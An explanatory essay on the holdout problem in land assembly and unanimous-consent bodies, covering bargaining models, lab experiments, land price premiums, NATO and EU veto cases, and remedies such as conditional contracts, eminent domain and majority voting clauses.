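Suppose the builder needs three plots. The complete site is worth 100 to her, each plot is worth 10 to its owner, and an incomplete site is worth nothing to her. She deals with the owners in a fixed order, every sale is final, and each deal splits the remaining gain equally between her and the seller. Everyone knows all these figures. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, solve this model by working backwards from the last sale.

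By the time the builder reaches the third owner, she has bought two plots that are useless on their own. The third plot is worth 10 to its owner and would complete a site worth 100, so a deal gives them 90 to share. He gets 10 plus half of the 90, or 55. What she paid for the first two plots doesn't affect this price, because she can't get that money back whether or not he sells.

When she bargains with the second owner, she expects to pay 55 for the last plot, so his plot is worth 45 to her. The first plot is worth only what is left after she pays for the other two.

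| Order of sale | Worth of the plot to the builder at that point | Gain to share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17.5 | 7.5 | 13.75 |
| Second | 45 | 35 | 27.5 |
| Third | 100 | 90 | 55 |

The builder pays 96.25 in all and keeps 3.75. The third owner gets four times as much as the first for an identical plot.

If the site needs a fourth plot and is still worth 100, the last three sellers would again get 96.25 between them. The first plot is then worth 3.75 to the builder, but its owner won't sell for less than 10. The builder never starts, although the project would have added 60 to the value of the land.

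If a site needs n plots, each worth R to its owner and nothing to the builder without the others, the builder goes ahead only if the finished site is worth at least (2ⁿ − 1) × R. With R = 10, that minimum is 70 for three plots, 150 for four, 310 for five and 10,230 for ten, although the ten plots together are worth only 100 to their owners.

The project fails because sales are final and an incomplete site is worth little, even though everyone knows what the land is worth to everyone else. If the builder could resell each unused plot for 10, she would lose less by failing to buy the last one, and the four sellers would get 13.75, 17.5, 25 and 40. She would keep 3.75 and the project would go ahead.

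She can also avoid the trap by making every payment conditional on all the owners signing. If the last owner refuses, she cancels the other deals and loses only her expected profit. Each deal still splits the gain equally, so each seller must gain as much as she does. With three plots, each seller gets 27.5 and she keeps 17.5, so all four parties gain 17.5. With four plots, each seller gets 22 and she keeps 12. Miceli and Segerson show that, with conditional payments, the builder goes ahead whenever the site is worth more than the separate plots.

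In their model the order of sale is fixed. Owners who can choose when to sell all want to sell last, which delays the project in other models that Miceli and Segerson review. A builder can respond by keeping the project secret. In 1964, Walt Disney wanted a large area of Florida swampland with hundreds of owners. His company bought thousands of acres through shell companies, as the American Economic Association's *Is it too hard for cities to get denser?* (2016) recounts. When a newspaper revealed the buyer in October 1965, the price of the remaining land soared.

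### Land assembly in the laboratory

*An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) tested whether owners hold out and whether they gain by it. Holding out was common under every set of rules tested and raised responders' earnings on average. When the parties could bargain over several rounds, nearly all the deals eventually closed. Costly delay made both sides less aggressive at the start.

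In *The holdout problem and urban sprawl* (2011), Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues then varied the number of sellers from one to four, and the buyer earned less as the number rose. Delay costs reduced holding out but left both sides with lower payoffs, because the remaining delays still cost them money. Competition between sellers reduced holding out and lowered the total price. In a further experiment, reported in *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-Assembly Problem*, the same group found that sellers bargained more aggressively when the buyer approached them in sequence, as one would expect from the model.

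These experiments may exaggerate the problem, because in most of them a seller could earn money only by selling above his cost, while a real owner who refuses still has his land. *Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2017) gave sellers a value for keeping their plots. A buyer needed two plots and made private offers to both owners for up to five rounds. Everyone's payoff fell by five percentage points with each extra round, and the buyer paid only if both owners sold. In a second version, the buyer could buy a less valuable substitute plot from someone else. In a third, the buyer could force a sale, and each side could spend money to influence the price.

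The surplus figures in this table come from the published article. The other two columns come from the draft that Winn and McCarter (2016) circulated earlier, which describes 45 negotiations in each version.

| Version | Surplus lost | Sellers who refused an offer above their own value | Average length in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two necessary owners | 18.8% | 22.6% | 4.2 |
| A substitute plot is available | 10.1% | 6.7% | 2.7 |
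| The buyer can force a sale | 19.4% | 4.3% | 1.4 |

Winn and McCarter blame buyers more than sellers for the delay. In the first version, buyers opened at 58.6 points on average, although 75 would have earned them the most in a single round. Their last offers averaged 69.5, and 60% of these were below 75. That benchmark is harsh on the buyers, though, because with five rounds and a small cost of delay, a buyer has good reason to start low and raise the offer slowly. Some of the low offers also succeeded.

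The power to force a sale ended most of the delay, but players wasted about as much money trying to influence the price. Buyers used the power against at least one owner in 44% of negotiations. In theory, each side should then have spent 5 points on influencing the price, but buyers and sellers each spent about 16. Some buyers also forced sales of land that was worth more to the owners. On a measure that counts only the surplus that the players could have lost, the version with forced sales scored 69% and the first version 46%. Winn and McCarter consider that measure too lenient, because players who can waste money on a price contest have more to lose.

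### Prices in real land markets

Researchers cannot see what a plot is worth to its owner, so they compare prices. If builders could easily combine small plots, they would keep doing so until land bought for assembly cost no more than similar land. A lasting premium suggests that something makes plots hard to combine.

In Los Angeles, Brooks and Lutz (2016), in *From Today's City to Tomorrow's City*, found that land bought for assembly sold for 15% to 40% more than other land. The higher estimates come from comparing similar properties, and the lower ones from comparing repeated sales of the same property. In Seattle, Cunningham found a premium of 18%, which was smaller for plots that made up more of the site. There was also some evidence that plots near the middle sold at a higher premium than plots at the edge, which a builder can more easily leave out.

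*Hold out in land assembly for residential development* (Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts, 2021) uses construction permits for apartment buildings in Flanders, covering 35,147 plots. Plots that already had buildings on them sold for 17% more if they were part of an assembly project, and the last plot bought for a project sold for a further 9%. Smaller plots had higher premiums, perhaps because a few thousand extra euros for one plot is unlikely to stop a project with a large budget. Empty plots had no premium, but builders were less likely to develop either kind of plot when a project needed several.

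The premium for the last plot fits the theory but is far smaller than in the example, where the last seller got four times as much as the first. Builders may avoid the worst case by buying in secret, using conditional contracts or choosing other sites. Projects that holdouts block produce no sale prices, so the data can exclude the most serious cases. In Flanders, projects with more plots were no less likely to go ahead, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum value that roughly doubles with every plot. However, builders probably don't apply for permits on sites they consider hopeless.

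Other explanations could account for part of the premium. According to the American Economic Association's summary, zoning rules can keep cities from building densely, which would raise the value of any site where dense building is allowed. Some owners also refuse to sell because they value their homes far above the market price, and they block the project without trying to profit from it.

### Sweden's entry into NATO

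States hold similar power when an organisation needs unanimous consent. A country can join the military alliance NATO only if every member ratifies its accession. Finland and Sweden applied in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, publicly objected. Miettinen and Vanberg cite his objection as a probable example of an aggressive pledge, because observers saw it as an attempt to extract concessions from the United States and other members.

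Turkey, Finland and Sweden signed a memorandum in Madrid in June 2022 that set out Turkey's main demands. Finland and Sweden promised not to support the YPG, a Kurdish militia in Syria, or the movement around the Turkish cleric Fethullah Gülen. They also promised to deal quickly with Turkish extradition requests and confirmed that they had no arms embargo against Turkey. Turkey ratified Finland's accession before Sweden's, and Finland joined NATO in April 2023. The Turkish parliament approved Sweden's accession in January 2024, and the Hungarian parliament followed a month later. Sweden joined on 7 March 2024, nearly 22 months after applying and 11 months after Finland.

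Some of what Turkey received is clearly connected to its veto. In autumn 2022, Sweden's arms export licensing agency allowed sales to Turkey again and cited the NATO application as a reason. Extraditions were harder to deliver because Swedish courts can block them. In December 2022, the Supreme Court blocked the extradition of Bülent Keneş, a journalist whom Erdoğan had publicly named.

Sweden's tougher terrorism laws are less clearly a concession to Turkey. Parliament changed the constitution in November 2022 to allow limits on terrorist groups' freedom of association, and Turkey welcomed the change. But the Swedish government had proposed it in 2021, before applying to join NATO, so Turkish pressure cannot have prompted the plan. It may have affected how quickly Sweden followed up with new criminal laws.

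The largest item came from the United States. Three days after the Turkish parliament's vote, the State Department approved the sale of F-16 fighter aircraft and equipment worth $23 billion. Turkey had asked for the aircraft in October 2021, before the dispute began. Turkey thus used its veto to get the aircraft, while members of the American Congress pressed it to lift the veto by making their support for the sale depend on Sweden's entry. We cannot tell from the timing alone which side gave up more.

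Hungary never presented a comparable list. Its politicians complained that Swedes had criticised the state of Hungarian democracy. Three days before the Hungarian vote, the two prime ministers announced that Hungary would buy four more Swedish Gripen fighters. Sweden gained an export order, so it is hard to call the deal a concession without knowing how favourable the terms were.

The harm from the delay is also hard to measure. Nobody attacked Sweden while it waited, but it lacked NATO's guarantee of mutual defence for 11 months after Finland joined.

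### Hungary and aid for Ukraine

In May 2023, Hungary blocked 500 million euros from the European Peace Facility, a fund that repays EU members for weapons they send to Ukraine. Hungary wanted a Ukrainian anti-corruption agency to remove the Hungarian bank OTP from its list of "sponsors of war". The agency suspended the listing that autumn, but Hungary kept blocking the money and asked for guarantees that the bank would not return to the list.

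The blocked sum eventually reached 6.6 billion euros. Hungary's previous government, led by Viktor Orbán, held it up for several years, according to the Czech news site Novinky's *Maďarsko nebude blokovat 160 miliard na vojenskou pomoc Ukrajině* (2026). A new government dropped the objection in June 2026. *Budapest Lifts Block on Ukraine Aid* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that EU officials still had to prepare the legal framework before member states gave their final approval. The veto continued after the concession on the bank and ended when the government changed, which suggests that Orbán's opposition to arming Ukraine mattered more than any concession the other members had failed to offer. Because the fund repays members, countries that had already sent weapons bore part of the cost of the delay.

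A larger dispute, over a four-year package of 50 billion euros in loans and grants for Ukraine, ended much sooner. Orbán vetoed the package in December 2023. He wanted the EU to renew the money each year by a unanimous vote, which would have let him block it every year. On 1 February 2024, all 27 leaders agreed to the full package, with an annual debate on how Ukraine was using the money and a possible review after two years, but no annual veto. Days earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported on an EU document that described how cutting off funds could damage Hungary's economy. Orbán's refusal delayed the decision by about seven weeks and won him very little of what he had openly demanded.

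Orbán may also have won the release of frozen EU money. On 13 December 2023, the day before the summit at which he used his veto, the European Commission gave Hungary access to about 10 billion euros that it had frozen over concerns about the independence of Hungarian judges. At the summit, Orbán left the room so that the other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said that Hungary had carried out the required judicial reforms, but the European Parliament doubted this and took the Commission to court. The timing is consistent with either a bargain or the Commission's explanation.

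Money that arrived after the vetoes ended is even harder to interpret. In October 2026, the EU lifted anti-corruption restrictions on Hungary and released 4.2 billion euros (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). Hungary had stopped blocking the military aid four months earlier. But the new government could have caused both changes by dropping its predecessor's foreign policy and satisfying the EU on corruption, so the release is not good evidence that a country gets paid for giving up a veto.

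### Paying only when everyone has signed

In theory, conditional contracts should rescue many projects. In the three-plot example, they should raise the builder's profit from 3.75 to 17.5. Collins and Isaac (2012), in *Holdout*, found in the laboratory that holdouts reliably caused large losses and that conditional contracts helped buyers and sellers reach agreement, but the buyers did not end up significantly better off.

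A conditional offer can still fail. Suppose the builder offers three owners 27.5 each if all of them sign. As in the ultimatum game with several responders, all three may refuse because each expects another to. The builder can prevent this by promising that if the deal falls through, anyone who signed gets a small bonus, say 2. Signing is then better for each owner whatever he expects the others to do. If another owner refuses, he earns 2, and if the others sign, he earns 17.5 more than his land is worth to him.

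Timothy Cason, Alex Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas tested such a *refund bonus* in an experiment that Tabarrok describes in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026). The project succeeded only if enough owners sold, but an owner who held out while the others sold could earn more than they did. In the second half of the sessions, the bonus raised the number of sales by 35%, and projects succeeded nearly twice as often.

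The builder pays the bonuses only if the project fails, when she has no income from it. If one of the three owners refuses no matter what, she owes 4 to the other two. She also has to keep the bonus below what an owner would gain from the sale, or he will hope that another owner refuses.

Under a conditional contract, an owner who has signed doesn't know whether he will have to move until the last owner signs, so he can't safely buy another house. The builder may also spend too little on planning, as the responder did in the holdup game. With three sellers and conditional contracts, she keeps only a quarter of each extra unit of value, so she will spend 1 on planning only if it adds at least 4. That share is still larger than the eighth she would keep under final sales.

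### Forcing the last owner to sell

Governments can remove an owner's veto through compulsory purchase, which Americans call eminent domain. The government takes the land and pays the owner what a court considers a fair price. It treats owners who want more money the same as owners who don't want to leave. If an owner values his house at 40 and the court sets the price at 10, he loses 30 even if the project is worthwhile, and the developer doesn't need to find out about his loss.

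Legal costs can use up the benefit, as they did in the experiment. In their draft, Winn and McCarter cite the city of Modesto in California, which bought a strip of land for 120,000 dollars in 2013 and spent 180,000 on legal fees. They also describe the case of New London, which the United States Supreme Court allowed in 2005 to take private homes for redevelopment. Seven families lost their property, but the developers never raised the money to build, and the land was still empty in 2014.

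A government could instead let the owners decide among themselves through a *land readjustment* district, where a majority of residents can outvote the holdouts. The American Economic Association's summary mentions this as a possible reform. The outvoted owners still lose their right to refuse, but the people who overrule them must accept the same terms.

### Letting a large majority bind the rest

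Lenders to governments have adopted a similar rule. When a government cannot repay its bonds, it asks the bondholders to exchange them for new ones that are worth less. If every holder must consent individually, one who refuses can still demand full payment, which the government can more easily make because the others accepted less. Argentina defaulted in 2001, and by 2010 holders of about 93% of its bonds had accepted much less than it owed them. Several funds that refused won a New York court order that barred Argentina from paying the other bondholders unless it also paid the funds. Argentina defaulted again in 2014, and in 2016 it agreed to pay four of the funds 4.65 billion dollars, about three quarters of what they claimed.

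Many newer bonds contain *collective action clauses*, which let holders of a large share of the debt, typically 75%, change the terms for everyone. Blocking a change then takes more than a quarter of the votes instead of a single bond, but a fund can still buy that many. If a government has issued ten series of bonds worth 100 million each and each series votes separately, a fund can block a change to one series with just over 25 million. If all ten vote together, it needs more than 250 million. When Greece restructured its debt in 2012, bonds issued under foreign law voted series by series, and holders of roughly 6 billion euros stayed out and received full payment. Newer clauses therefore allow a single vote across all series, usually on condition that every holder gets the same offer, so that the majority can't impose worse terms on the minority than on itself.

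The EU takes most decisions by *qualified majority voting*, which requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. Foreign policy, taxation and some financial decisions still need unanimity. Miettinen and Vanberg quote a 2019 European Commission statement that the unanimity rule had blocked important tax proposals for years. Under a qualified majority, Hungary could not have stopped the 6.6 billion euros alone, because a blocking minority must include at least four states.

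But members who lose a vote may refuse to comply. In September 2015, EU ministers voted to distribute 120,000 asylum seekers among the member states over the objections of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Hungary accepted none of the people assigned to it. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had broken the law, but the scheme had already expired. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) cites Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli's argument that unanimity may be the only rule that members of an international organisation will respect if nobody can enforce its decisions. The EU has courts and can fine members, so it can depart further from unanimity than most organisations.

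A veto can also be hard to remove. EU leaders can move a policy area from unanimity to majority voting without rewriting the treaties, but only by unanimous decision. A country that profits from its veto has little reason to agree unless the others compensate it in advance.

### Going ahead without the blocker

In 2005, Edith Macefield refused $750,000 for her house in Seattle, so the developers redrew their plans and built a shopping mall around three sides of it. Similarly, Finland and Sweden had planned to join NATO together, but Finland joined without waiting for Sweden. A party has much less bargaining power when the project can go ahead without it, as in the experiment with the substitute plot.

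When one party opts out, the others usually have to accept a smaller or less convenient project, or pay the missing party's share. If countries that would cover a tenth of a loan's risk stay out, the rest must each take on about 11% more. Opting out can also attract members who would not have dared to block the whole plan. By November 2026, with Orbán out of office, several prime ministers wanted to stay out of a 45-billion-euro EU loan for Ukraine, according to The Irish Times' *Viktor Orbán may be gone, but Europe's Ukraine funding headache remains* (2026). An opt-out lets them avoid the cost without stopping the loan, whereas a veto would have exposed each of them to pressure from all the other members.

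This remedy doesn't work when the missing party is essential to the project. NATO could not have admitted Sweden without Turkey's consent, and a railway cannot skip a plot in the middle of its route.

### Why members often let a proposal pass

Most members of organisations that decide by consensus don't block everything they dislike. Van Elteren and Kleshnina offer a possible explanation using a model of repeated votes. A member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it, and the proposal passes unless someone vetoes it. A member who opposes it compares what he would gain now by blocking it with what he would lose later if the others cooperated less with him. If the later loss is larger, he stands aside, and the official record shows agreement.

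Suppose two members take turns proposing. A proposal that passes gives the proposer x and takes x from the other member, and a member who casts a veto loses 0.5. In a single round, the responder would accept any x up to 0.5. If the rounds repeat and the discount factor is δ = 0.8, the members could agree to make only proposals with no real content after any veto. A responder who accepts a proposal of 0.9 loses 0.9 now, gains 0.9 on his next turn, and so on. The whole series is worth −0.9 / (1 + 0.8), or −0.5, to him, the same as vetoing and getting nothing afterwards. He will therefore accept demands of up to 0.9. In general, the limit is the loss from a veto multiplied by 1 + δ, so more patient members accept larger demands.

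But the punishment may not be credible. After a veto, the next proposer is supposed to make an empty proposal, yet she would do better by proposing 0.5. The responder would let it pass, since blocking would leave him no better off. If proposers are free to moderate their demands, the threat can no longer support larger ones, and the members can settle on 0.5 each time. Limiting the proposals that members may make, or charging them for departing from the agreed one, can restore the threat. Letting proposers moderate their demands therefore keeps agreements coming but reduces the burden that any agreement can place on a reluctant member.

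Van Elteren and Kleshnina also let computer programs learn a version of the game by trial and error. In this version, members who let a proposal pass during a punishment had a chance of restoring normal relations. The threat of further vetoes was credible only if the probability of another round was between about 22% and 34%. With a lower probability, the future mattered too little to deter a veto, and with a higher one, members would rather make up than carry out the punishment. The programs still agreed often outside this range, even when one of them could have gained by changing its behaviour. Members may therefore appear restrained only because they haven't discovered that a veto would benefit them.

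In a larger group, the member least willing to let a proposal through determines how far the group can go, however many others object or approve. New commitments should be the hardest to pass, because a veto usually leaves the existing rules in place. The countries that govern Antarctica decide by consensus, and van Elteren and Kleshnina examined 366 of their proposals since 1991. Members adopted 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements at the meeting where they were introduced, but only 38% of proposals for new ones. In 2025, they approved a revised management plan for one colony of emperor penguins while still disagreeing about special protection for the species.

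Revisions may pass more often because they are routine, so the gap does not measure the effect of the veto. The records contain few open refusals of new proposals. Members more often postponed them or agreed on something without a formal decision, and the minutes seldom record who was unwilling or what it would have taken to persuade them.
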